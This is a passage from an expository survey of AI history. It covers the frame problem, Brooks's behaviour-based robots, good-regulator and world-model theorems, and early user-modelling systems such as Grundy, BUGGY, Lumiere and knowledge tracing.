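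Pinker objects that thousands of scientists, working over centuries and correcting one another's errors, made the connections Fodor admires. A single person reasoning for a few seconds does nothing of the kind, and few people would work out unaided that a metal need not be solid. This objection removes Fodor's most impressive cases but leaves ordinary ones. People who bet on horses usually consider age, jockey and past performance. They would also see that it is relevant if the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, though nobody would have listed that in advance.

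The other objection is that a program can be open to any fact without inspecting every fact. Pinker describes networks in which each unit stands for a possible belief. Each unit strengthens the units whose beliefs agree with its own and weakens those whose beliefs don't, until the network settles into a consistent whole. For example, the thought that mercury is liquid can activate the fact that water is liquid only at some temperatures, which suggests that metals might melt and freeze too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions a similar appeal to search engines, which instantly find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin", but only after somebody has thought of searching for the two words together. In Pinker's networks, links learned from experience could bring such ideas together. In 2005 this was a proposal supported by small demonstrations, and Pinker acknowledged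 that all such models might fail.

In 2005 Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes run in parallel, each responding to its own kind of event. The processes compete, and the winner's output is broadcast to all the others, so no central program has to draw up a list like the third robot's. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, suggests that sentences of ordinary language could combine the outputs of separate mental modules. Both proposals show how relevance might emerge without an exhaustive search, but the specialised processes still have to detect what is relevant to them, and that ability needs its own explanation.

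### Dreyfus and the background

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought that knowing what matters could not come from stored facts at all. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) recalls Marvin Minsky's proposal to store descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, along with the facts that normally matter in each. The program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. If it needs a second description to do that, it needs a third to select the second, and so on without end. Cyc's staff met a practical form of this regress when they had to choose among the system's contexts.

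Dreyfus argued that people escape this problem through skill. A teacher in a familiar classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners and attends to the chalk on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the windows stand out as things to open. The teacher does not need to look up the fact that writing on the board leaves the windows as they were. Years in classrooms have changed how the room looks to the teacher, and Dreyfus held that this familiarity cannot be expressed as a list of facts. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument about people and office machines.

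Dreyfus found a possible mechanism in Walter Freeman's studies of smell in rabbits. Freeman reported that the whole olfactory bulb takes part in recognising each smell, and that learning a new smell changes the patterns for all the others. He contrasted this with computers, where each item has its own address and adding one doesn't change the rest. Dreyfus concluded that the brain responds to significance directly, without representations. He also concluded that the same things would matter to a machine only if it had a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains.

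The regress is a strong objection to Minsky's proposal, because rules for selecting rules must stop somewhere, but it does not show that they must stop in a human body. A neural network trained on examples can recognise a birthday party without using a description of one. Each training example also slightly changes numbers that the network uses for everything else, which gives it the property that Freeman thought set brains apart. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the frame problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance in context, and a trained network is a candidate solution on that definition.

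### Smith and the limits of proof

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) recounts that the people who met to assess the threat concluded it wasn't real, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The designers had not thought of the moon. Nobody had listed Khrushchev's travels as relevant to reading a radar screen either, but the people assessing the threat saw that they were.

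Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, used the case to ask what it means to prove a program correct. A programmer starts from a model of the problem, which leaves most of the world out. Both the specification of what the program should do and the program itself are based on that model. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets the specification. Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification doesn't exclude 1. If 1 is then excluded, the program may still return −1 and −14.

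Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency", because the proof only compares one description with another, not with the world. The moonrise would have caused the same alarm in a system that had passed such a proof. A simulation has the same limit because it also runs on the model.

A better specification cannot close the gap completely because, as with McCarthy's annoying puzzle-solver, someone can always raise a possibility that nobody thought to mention. Smith imagines ordering refrigerators from a supplier. The contract can fix the temperature, power, price and volume, but it probably won't include a rule against flinging things across the kitchen when the door opens, or an exception to the temperature limit if the owner puts a toaster inside and switches it on. People use common sense to fill in what a contract leaves out, but the programs of 1985 had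 no common sense.

Later experience supports Smith. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* describes a project that collects versions of a tiny program that have been proven correct. The program pads text to a given width. One version adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter with vowel marks, because a reader sees one character where the computer's encoding has several, and the proof covers only the encoding.

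Smith's argument limits what a proof can establish but doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence. Smith notes that people accept most programs because they have worked reliably where they are used. Learning from data gives a system some of that exposure to the world before it is used, but recordings also leave things out. A warning system trained on a month of radar in which the moon never crossed the beam would be no better prepared for the moon.

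### What language models change

Language models can now identify which facts matter in many everyday situations, although nobody has listed those facts for them. If you tell one that the lift is out of order and ask whether the delivery robot can take a parcel upstairs, it will take the broken lift into account without a rule about lifts.

Language models weight information instead of sorting it into lists. The network compares each word with the words before it and calculates how much each earlier word should count. Each time it does this for a thousand-word passage, it makes about half a million comparisons, which a modern chip completes in a fraction of a second. General knowledge, such as what bombs do to nearby batteries, is spread through the network's numbers, so the network doesn't have to search a store of a trillion sentences. It can also give irrelevant consequences a weight close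 to zero, so it doesn't have to write each one down like Dennett's third robot.

Fodor's claim that no computational method exists is therefore out of date for everyday reasoning. He may still be right that any belief can bear on any other, but it no longer follows that a machine must check them all. Dreyfus was right that a list would not work, but a machine can pick out much of what matters to people without the human-like body he thought it needed. A defender could answer that the models learn what is relevant from text written by people with bodies. That is probably true, and it suggests that the models will be weaker on things people rarely write down, such as how a loaded trolley pulls when one wheel sticks.

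McCarthy doubted that anyone could give a probability to a bridge in the missionaries puzzle, since the whole situation is invented. A language model does assign a low probability to the words "they walk to the bridge", because people who solve such puzzles in print seldom write that. This is enough for the model to interpret the puzzle as intended, but it could mislead a program that plans a real crossing near a bridge, because the probability reflects what people write about rivers rather than the actual river. Dennett's story is a poor test because a model's response may also reflect what people have written. The story is so well known that the model may have read the answer, and only unfamiliar cases can show how far its ability to judge what matters extends.

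The qualification problem now arises in the instructions people give. A request that a software agent free up disk space is a specification in Smith's sense, and it doesn't mention keeping the only copy of the accounts. A capable model will usually infer that condition, which no earlier program could do. But it can use only the information it receives, so if nothing on the disk shows that the copy is the only one, the model has no basis for applying the condition.

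Neither the model nor anyone else can confirm that it includes everything that will matter. With Reiter's axioms, a programmer could at least read the list of causes and notice that the visitor with the chair was missing. A network has no such list, so its developers have to test it to find out what it leaves out, and they have to choose the tests without knowing what will matter.

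## Can a machine act well without a world model?

If nobody can list in advance what will matter, an engineer could leave out the model and have the robot sense its surroundings instead. Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built robots this way in the 1980s. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense the right parts of it often enough. A companion paper, "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), held that explicit representations "simply get in the way" (quoted in Quanta Magazine).

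Brooks doubted that one general description of a scene could serve every purpose, because what matters changes with the task. A description that helps a monkey reach some bananas is useless for deciding whether they are rotten. Brooks also argued from evolution that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, whereas human expert knowledge is only a few hundred years old. He acknowledged that the dates would fit equally well if symbols were the key invention and made later progress fast, but he replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his.

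### Allen and Herbert

Brooks called his design the *subsumption architecture*. Its control program consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors, and higher layers can override lower ones. Brooks describes three layers on his first robot, Allen, which measured distances with sonar.

Allen's lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object detected. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so an object half a metre away pushed 16 times as hard as one two metres away. The layer added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, drove the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped Allen if something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room and moved away when anyone approached.

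The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it picked a random direction and added it to the pushes from obstacles. The sum replaced the first layer's steering command, but the stopping reflex kept working.

The third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the random direction. Avoiding obstacles could push Allen off course, so this layer measured how far the wheels had carried the robot and corrected its heading.

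None of Allen's layers kept a list of objects or predicted where anything would be, so the robot had no record of the room that could go out of date. If someone put a chair in its way, the next echoes changed and so did its steering. Shakey's database, by contrast, stayed wrong after someone moved a box until the sensors corrected it.

Herbert, a later robot, took empty soda cans from people's desks. One part of its program found a can and drove the robot until the arm was lined up with it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's program monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it, because no part of the program required the can to be on a desk.

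These robots needed very little computation. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry ran three layers on a chip with 256 logic gates. But Brooks did not yet know how to make more than about a dozen such behaviours work together.

### What the sensors cannot reach

Kirsh (1991) replied to "Intelligence without Representation" in the same volume of the journal, in a paper titled *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*. He agreed that sensing could control far more behaviour than AI researchers had assumed. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. A player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. He concluded that action without thought works if the agent can perceive enough cues and its moves have no irreversibly bad consequences.

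Kirsh doubted the claim, which he attributed to Brooks, that 97% of human activity needs no world model. Someone making tea for guests has to put out the right number of cups for people in another room, and arrange the tray to suit the items still to be placed and the route to the parlour. Other tasks require predicting what people will do, taking precautions or following advice. In all these cases something that bears on the action is out of sight or has not happened yet, so the agent needs an internal representation of it. Kirsh also answered the objection that consulting memory is too slow for real-time action. He pointed out that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, so some reasoning with concepts must be fast.

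The hospital robot faces a task of this kind when it chooses a route, because it has to commit to the corridor or the nine-step detour before it can see the door. Kirsh allowed that a designer can tune a machine in advance to what will happen. A designer who knows that the door is closed two times in three can build in the rule "take the detour", and the robot then needs no model because the designer has already used one.

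Suppose a nurse tells the robot, as it sets off, that the door is open. The chance that the door is closed when the robot arrives two steps later is 0.34, so the corridor takes 4 + 10 × 0.34 = 7.4 steps on average, which is fewer than the detour. If the nurse's report is already two steps old when the robot sets off, the chance rises to 0.51 and the detour is better again. The designer could program a rule for each age of report, but would need more rules for every other door and destination. A robot that stores the report and the door's transition rule can work out all these cases itself.

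Kirsh went further and concluded that household robots would sometimes need symbolic representations. His examples show that a machine needs something to stand in for what is absent, but this might be a trained network's internal numbers instead of symbols.

### How maps came back

Brooks's own laboratory soon built a robot with a map. Toto, which Brooks describes in the same paper, had twelve sonars and a compass. Its lower layers made it follow walls and avoid collisions, and a middle layer recognised landmarks such as corridors. Each new landmark got its own small program, linked to the programs for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the links and guided the robot from place to place. Maja Matarić, who ran the experiments, later added expectations about which landmark should come next, so that Toto could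 recover after getting lost. Toto's network represented places it could not currently sense and predicted what it would meet on the way, even though the robot had no central database.

A robot in an unfamiliar building needs a map to work out where it is, but it needs to know where it is to draw the map. From the mid-1980s, researchers developed *simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM), which estimates both together. The program predicts the robot's new position from how its wheels have turned, compares the sensor readings with those expected from the map, and adjusts both the position and the map.

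Suppose a robot drives around a floor in ten legs of ten metres and recognises the lift doors where it started. Because its wheels slipped, its map shows the robot one metre away from the doors. If every leg was equally unreliable, the program corrects the map by moving the end of the first leg by 10 centimetres, the end of the fifth by 50, and so on, together with the walls recorded along the way. Many driverless cars also use detailed maps.

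Early robot vacuum cleaners worked without maps. In 2002 iRobot, a company that Brooks had co-founded, released the Roomba, which spiralled, followed walls and set off in a new direction when it bumped into something. This method suits floors because cleaning a patch twice does no harm and the robot can return later to a patch it missed, but it takes more time. A robot that covered patches purely at random would miss about 37% of the floor after sweeping an area equal to the whole floor, and 5% after sweeping three times that area.

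In 2015 iRobot released the Roomba 980, which used a camera to build a map and clean in rows. Rivals already sold robots that made maps. A map also lets an owner send the robot to a room it can't see. Mapping robots still have bumpers because chairs, unlike walls, often move between cleanings. A stored fact is useful only while it stays true, so Brooks's advice to sense the world directly instead of relying on a model still holds for things that change quickly.

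### The good regulator theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that successful machines must contain models. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", where a regulator is anything that keeps something steady, as a thermostat does. People still cite the title as if it were what the paper proved. For example, Pang and Sayama (2026), in *Business World Model*, take it to imply that optimal regulation requires a model of the system's dynamics.

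Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and it covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. Suppose a heater detects whether the weather is cold, mild or hot, and keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching to high, low or off. The simplest optimal regulator has one setting for each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby count it as a model because the settings correspond to the weather, but it can't predict tomorrow's weather or what a different setting would do.

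A heater that chooses at random between two equally good elements in cold weather performs as well as one that always uses the same element, but the theorem excludes it as unnecessarily complex. In a cellar that stays at the same temperature all year, the simplest regulator is always off, yet it also qualifies as a model under the theorem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this last objection, that a policy of doing the same thing in every state would qualify.

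In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repaired the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They call a regulator good if, from some set of starting conditions, it and its surroundings stay within acceptable limits forever. They proved that an observer can interpret such a regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and that these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive. This holds for every good regulator in their setting, including those whose sensors give incomplete information. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, such as "the room is in some acceptable state". The repaired theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's robots, since it doesn't require a model that could predict anything useful.

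### What an agent with many goals must contain

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change and the agent always sees the true state. The agent accepts goals with up to n stages, such as "reach the door, wait until it opens, then go back". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then reconstruct every transition probability p, with an error of at most

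√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose the hospital robot can also move backwards and sees the door perfectly. The experimenter gives it a goal that is met if, over 50 waits at the closed door, the robot bets correctly that the door will open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action shows which bet it has chosen. Because the door opens one time in ten, an optimal robot picks "more than r" when r is 4 or less and "at most r" when r is 5 or more. The experimenter can infer the probability of 0.1 from the switch at 5 out of 50, even if the robot has never stored that number.

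The guarantee is weak for short goals. With p = 0.1 and a failure rate of 10%, the maximum error is 0.045 for goals of up to 101 stages, but 0.15 for goals of up to ten stages. An agent could stay within the larger limit without having learned that the door ever opens. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about the next state, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. This exception fits robots like Allen, whose lower layers respond only to what is happening now.

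The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

"Contain" has a limited meaning here. Richens and colleagues point out that they show the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that even action policies can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. An agent can acquire this information through trial and error, so the theorem doesn't show that engineers have to build a separate model.

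Another objection is that no real agent is competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent that acts only on its goal and the current state must fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Richens's agents may also use their history, so this result doesn't refute the theorem, but it makes the assumption of uniform competence look unrealistic. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, and note that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't affect its goals. Their test compares the recovered probability with the true one, which the tester must already know.

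Real agents also rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that have incomplete sensors or act partly at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". It depends on two assumptions. The goals refer to the true states, which the agent may reach without knowing it, and the agent has unlimited time, so moving at random is good enough after the first choice. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying world at all.

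### Which tasks need no model

A machine can act well without a world model if its sensors detect everything that should affect its next action, and if its mistakes are minor and reversible. Gripping a can and avoiding obstacles meet these conditions, as does cleaning a floor when nobody minds how long it takes. For tasks that depend on things its sensors don't detect, a designer can build in the right responses, as long as the machine has few goals and its surroundings behave as the designer expected.

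Acting without a world model becomes impractical when people can give the machine new goals that take many steps and depend on things it can't currently see. A general-purpose household robot would face such goals every day. It would need to predict how its actions affect whatever those goals depend on, but it could rely on its sensors for much of the rest.

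## Why did programs that guessed what users knew or wanted fail?

A robot can check a door by looking at it again, but a program can only infer what a person knows or wants from what they type and click. Researchers began trying to do this in the late 1970s.

### Grundy

Grundy, one of the first such programs, recommended novels. The 1988 *Preface* to a volume on user modelling gives it as one possible starting point for the field. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) compares Grundy with a librarian who sizes up a stranger and then asks a few questions. Rich wanted the program to infer most of its user model, because questionnaires annoy people and psychologists had found that people describe themselves unreliably.

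Grundy asked new users for a few words about themselves. Each word could trigger one or more *stereotypes*, bundles of traits that tend to go together. Each trait had a value from −5 to 5 and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. When two stereotypes gave different values for a trait, Grundy averaged them, weighted by confidence. The "sports person" stereotype gave the taste for romance a value of −5 with a confidence of 500. If another stereotype gave it a value of 3 with a confidence of 700, the result was (−5 × 500 + 3 × 700) ÷ 1,200, or about −0.3. Grundy would then treat the reader as nearly indifferent to romance, although both stereotypes predicted a strong preference, one against it and one for it.

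Grundy was designed to avoid asking users questions, but in Rich's sample session it needed four to find one mistake. A man included "Jewish" among the words he used to describe himself. Grundy inferred an interest in religious questions and liberal politics, and suggested a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When he turned it down, Grundy asked about the characters, the romance and the politics before asking about religion, where its guess was wrong.

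Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. They said they might like 102 of the 141 books it chose with the user model (72%), and 54 of the 114 it chose at random (47%). The model clearly helped, but part of the gain may have come from better descriptions rather than better choices of books. Grundy also used the model to select which features of a book to describe, whereas for the random books it picked the features at random too. Nobody checked whether people enjoyed the books.

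Several stereotypes predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science, and the prediction was right for nine of the ten users they applied to. The tenth user matched three of these stereotypes, so the prediction could be wrong even when several stereotypes agreed. Rich also set the initial value for suspense too high in the stereotype for men, because she was thinking of American men in general and the men who used Grundy were mostly intellectuals. The program lowered the value as more of them used it.

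None of this made Grundy a failure, because a user could simply reject a bad suggestion and Grundy would offer another book. A teaching program has less room for error because it has to find out what a particular pupil has misunderstood.

### BUGGY and the catalogue of errors

In the mid-1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton began to study how children get sums wrong. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his errors were random. Asked for 2975 + 1828, he wrote 3191. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote the digit he should have carried and forgot the other, so 5 + 8 gave 1 and 9 + 8 gave 1. He made the same mistake in multiplication. Because he did his working on scrap paper, the teacher concluded that he couldn't do word problems either.

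Brown and Burton therefore treated a pupil's method as a correct procedure with a small fault, which they called a *bug*. They broke subtraction into steps, such as finding the difference in a column or borrowing from the next one, and gave each step a correct version and several faulty ones. Their program could switch in a faulty version to predict the answers a pupil with that bug would give, then compare them with a real pupil's answers, digit by digit. The best-known account of the work is their 1978 paper on diagnostic models. By the 1980s, researchers using a successor program had analysed thousands of tests and observed 76 different subtraction bugs.

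One wrong answer rarely identifies a bug. Suppose a pupil writes 50 − 25 = 35. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists at least four bugs that would produce that answer.

| What the pupil does | 50 − 25 | 62 − 44 | 70 − 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 35 | 22 | 53 |
| Copies the bottom digit when the top digit is 0 | 35 | 18 | 53 |
| Adds ten to borrow but never reduces the next column | 35 | 28 | 57 |
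| Makes that mistake only when the top digit is 0 | 35 | 18 | 57 |
| Subtracts correctly | 25 | 18 | 47 |

The second sum separates the first and third bugs from the other two, but those two both give the correct answer, 18, so it takes a third sum to tell them apart. A careless slip could also produce any of these answers once, and pupils often have two or more bugs at the same time. The 76 bugs make 2,850 possible pairs, and a child may do only 20 sums before losing patience.

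People are poor at choosing sums that would show which faulty method a pupil is using. Brown and Burton turned their program into a game, also called BUGGY, in which teachers had to diagnose a simulated pupil. One team saw that the pupil made 17 + 5 equal 13 and tried two similar sums. They decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit within each column. This fitted all three answers, but so did the pupil's real method, which was to add up every digit in the sum. The team discovered their mistake only when the program showed them the pupil's answer to 21 + 39, which was 15 and by their theory should have been 51. If they had begun tutoring the pupil on their first theory, they would have been correcting an error the pupil was not making.

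### Errors that kept changing

Collecting more sums from a pupil would solve the problem if the pupil's bug stayed the same throughout. Brown and VanLehn had assumed it would, because a fault in a computer program stays until somebody repairs it. They describe their first reaction to evidence that pupils switched between bugs as "shock and disbelief".

They proposed that a pupil who has missed part of a method gets stuck and improvises. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, traces one case to textbooks that introduced borrowing only with two-column sums, where the column to borrow from is both the next column and the leftmost one. A pupil who has learned both descriptions gets stuck on 365 − 109, where these are different columns. Borrowing from the leftmost column gives 166, borrowing from the next one gives the correct 256, and borrowing without reducing either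 column gives 266. One child did all three on different sums in a single test.

The gap in that child's method was stable, but the bug was only the latest way around it, so a program that recorded the bug in its model of the child was tracking the wrong thing. *Repair Theory* tried to derive the bugs from the gaps. Its rules produced 21 of the bugs that researchers had observed but left most of the known ones unexplained. They also produced ten bugs that researchers had not yet seen and one so absurd that they doubted any child would have it. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, an early developer of computer-based teaching, called such confidence in fixed rules of behaviour "romantic and too optimistic" in *Observations about the Application of Artificial Intelligence Research to Education*, although he thought the attention to bugs was one of the field's most important contributions.

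In *Studies of Diagnosis and Remediation with High School Algebra Students* (1989), Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues tested whether diagnosing pupils' errors led to better teaching. They showed some pupils what they had done wrong and why it didn't work, and showed others only the correct method again. Both groups improved more than pupils who had no tutoring, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the two kinds of help. If errors are unstable, this is not surprising, because a pupil may be making a different error by the time the lesson comes, while reteaching fills the gap in knowledge whichever error it produced. The study tested only one kind of remedy in school algebra, and a better one might have shown a benefit, but the result removed the main practical reason for building detailed catalogues of errors.

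John Self, a British researcher on tutoring systems, drew the practical lessons in *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling* (1990). He advised designers not to guess what they could get the pupil to tell them, and not to diagnose what they couldn't treat. For example, a program that offers the same explanation for three different misunderstandings doesn't need to tell them apart. He also wanted tutoring programs to act as fallible collaborators instead of pretending to know everything, so that a wrong guess about the pupil would do less damage.

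### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Microsoft's researchers faced the same problem with office software, where nobody sets the user a test and the program doesn't know the right answer. Eric Horvitz and colleagues began the Lumiere project in 1993 and described it in *The Lumière Project* (1998). Before asking a program to guess what users needed, they tested whether people could. Experts in the spreadsheet program Excel watched users' screens from another room and typed advice that appeared on the screen.

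The experts could often recognise a goal eventually, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice did more harm than expected. Users took it seriously even though the researchers had told them the help system was experimental. They would drop what they were doing and try the feature it described. The expert in the other room mistook this for proof that the guess had been right and sent more advice in the same direction. With practice, the experts learned to say less and to begin with "if you are trying to...".

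Lumiere replaced the expert with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The causes were things the program couldn't observe, such as the user's goal, expertise and need for help, and the effects were actions it could detect. For example, a user who is stuck may open one menu after another, pause, undo a command, or close a dialogue box without using it. The program also considered what the user had selected, which skills the user had shown, and any words typed into the help box. It gave older actions less weight because a user's goals change.

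These made-up figures show how such a network combines evidence. Suppose a user needs help at one moment in 20, and that people pause 60% of the time when they need help and 20% of the time when they don't. A pause then raises the probability that the user needs help from 5% to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.19), or about 14%. It rises no further because most pauses have other causes, such as a telephone call. Suppose the user has also been searching through menus, which half of the people who need help do, compared with 5% of those who don't. The probability then rises to 61%. The program still has to work out what kind of help the user needs. If its best guess is right half the time, the chance that the user wants the help it offers is about 31%.

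Office 97 included an animated Office Assistant, usually a paperclip that people called Clippy, but it left out most of Lumiere. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the product used Bayesian methods to interpret questions that users typed. It used simpler rules to decide when to offer unrequested tips. These rules were based on a few recent actions and didn't combine evidence over time, and the Assistant kept no lasting profile of what a user could already do. For instance, typing "Dear" and a name at the top of a page brought up an offer of help with the letter, whether the user was writing a first letter or wrote ten a day.

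Many users hated the Office Assistant. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001, ran advertisements joking that its paperclip character was out of work, and removed it from Office 2007.

The Assistant's failure is strong evidence against its crude rules for interrupting, but weaker evidence about what a good user model could have done. The full Lumiere system would at least have learned that an experienced letter writer didn't need help with letters. We don't know whether it would have succeeded, because nobody released it to millions of users. The study with the Excel experts suggests that even a skilled human observer would have interrupted people wrongly quite often.

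### When is an interruption worth making?

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz treated each interruption as a bet. A program should act when the expected benefit of acting is greater than that of doing nothing. Suppose an offer that the user wants gains 1 unit, an offer that the user doesn't want costs 3, and staying silent counts as zero. If p is the probability that the user wants the offer, the program should make it only if

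p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 > 0

which means that p must be above 0.75. More generally, the threshold is the cost of a wrong offer divided by the sum of that cost and the gain from a right one.

In the example above, pausing and searching through menus raised the probability that the user needed help from 5% to 61%, which is still below the 75% needed to justify an offer. If the program makes the offer anyway, it loses 0.55 units on average, even if it always guesses the right kind of help. To reach 75%, the program would need evidence that is 57 times as common among people who want help as among people who don't. The two signals together are only 30 times as common.

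This explains how a program can guess what its users want much better than chance and still annoy them. A wrong offer does a lot of harm because it breaks the user's concentration, while a right one has limited benefit because the user could have opened the help menu. Wrong offers also make later ones less useful, because users may start closing the Assistant without reading it. A good offer might then gain only half a unit, which would raise the threshold to 86%.

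The designer can lower the threshold by making errors less harmful. Suppose the program shows a small button instead of an animated character. An unwanted button does 0.1 of harm, and a wanted one brings 0.8 of benefit because some users overlook it. The threshold falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%, so even the 14% chance after a single pause would justify showing the button. SwiftFile, an IBM add-on for email, used this approach around 2000. It put three buttons above each message, one for each of the folders where the user was most likely to file it. Wrong guesses did little harm because the user could still file the message in the usual way.

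Better evidence of what users know or want would help too. Researchers in context-aware computing later tried to get it from sensors. The programs that succeeded on a large scale got it from other users.

### Knowledge tracing

*Knowledge Tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1995) described a student model that did not try to explain a pupil's mistakes. For each skill, such as a rule for solving equations, it kept one number, the probability that the pupil had learned it. The model also used four other probabilities, which the researchers estimated from earlier pupils' answers: that a pupil knows the skill at the start, learns it at each attempt, guesses correctly without knowing it, or answers wrongly despite knowing it.

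Suppose a pupil has a 40% chance of already knowing a skill, a 10% chance of learning it during an attempt if they don't, a 20% chance of guessing correctly without knowing it, and a 10% chance of slipping despite knowing it. The pupil's first answer is correct. Either the pupil knew the skill and didn't slip (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), or the pupil didn't know it and guessed (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). The probability that the pupil knew it is therefore 0.36 ÷ 0.48, or 75%, and the chance that they learned it during the attempt raises the estimate to 77.5%. After a second correct answer the estimate is just under 95%, and after a third it is 99%. The tutoring program kept setting problems on a skill until the estimate passed 95%, then moved on.

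The designers had replaced a question that had thousands of possible answers with one that had only two. Each of the pupil's responses is direct evidence about which of the two is correct, and data from earlier pupils supply information that one child's responses can't. Mistakes also do little harm. If the estimate is too low, the pupil does a few unnecessary problems, and if it is too high, the error will show up in a later lesson.

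These models became a standard part of tutoring software. Pane, Griffin and colleagues (2014) ran the best large test of such software, a randomised study in 147 American schools of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that used knowledge tracing. They found no benefit in the first year. In the second year, the course raised the average high-school pupil from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The study tested the whole course, including its textbook and its advice to teachers, so we can't tell from it how much the student model contributed.

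Beck and Chang pointed out in *Identifiability* (2007) that classes with different knowledge can produce the same average scores. Suppose 40% of a class know a skill at the start and answer correctly 90% of the time, while the rest guess correctly 20% of the time. On average, 48% of the class will get the first problem right. The same is true of a class in which nobody knows the skill and everyone guesses correctly 48% of the time. If pupils in both classes learn at the same rate, and those who know the skill make mistakes equally often, the two averages will stay equal at every later attempt. A model fitted to those averages could predict them perfectly and still be badly wrong about what the pupils know. Looking at each pupil's sequence of answers helps, because pupils who know a skill tend to get it right more consistently than those who are guessing.

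In 2015 researchers at Stanford replaced the four quantities with a neural network and reported much better predictions. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer found in *How Deep Is Knowledge Tracing?* (2016) that the older model did about as well once it accounted for factors such as forgetting and differences in ability. The network had learned useful regularities in pupils' behaviour but not a richer model of their thinking.

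### Recommendation from many users

Rich had hoped that Grundy would form its own stereotypes from patterns among its users, but 23 people were too few. Companies such as Amazon and Netflix later had millions. Their programs look for people with similar histories, or products that the same people tend to choose, and nobody has to write down why those products go together. If a few thousand people like both Pynchon and gardening manuals, a program needs no stereotype to recommend books to another reader with the same tastes.

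The Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, shows how well programs could predict one person's tastes. Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,000 customers and offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict ratings with 10% less error than its own program. This took nearly three years, and the winning team's predictions were still typically off by about 0.86 stars on a five-star scale, so the program could easily mistake a film that a customer would find mediocre for one the customer would like.

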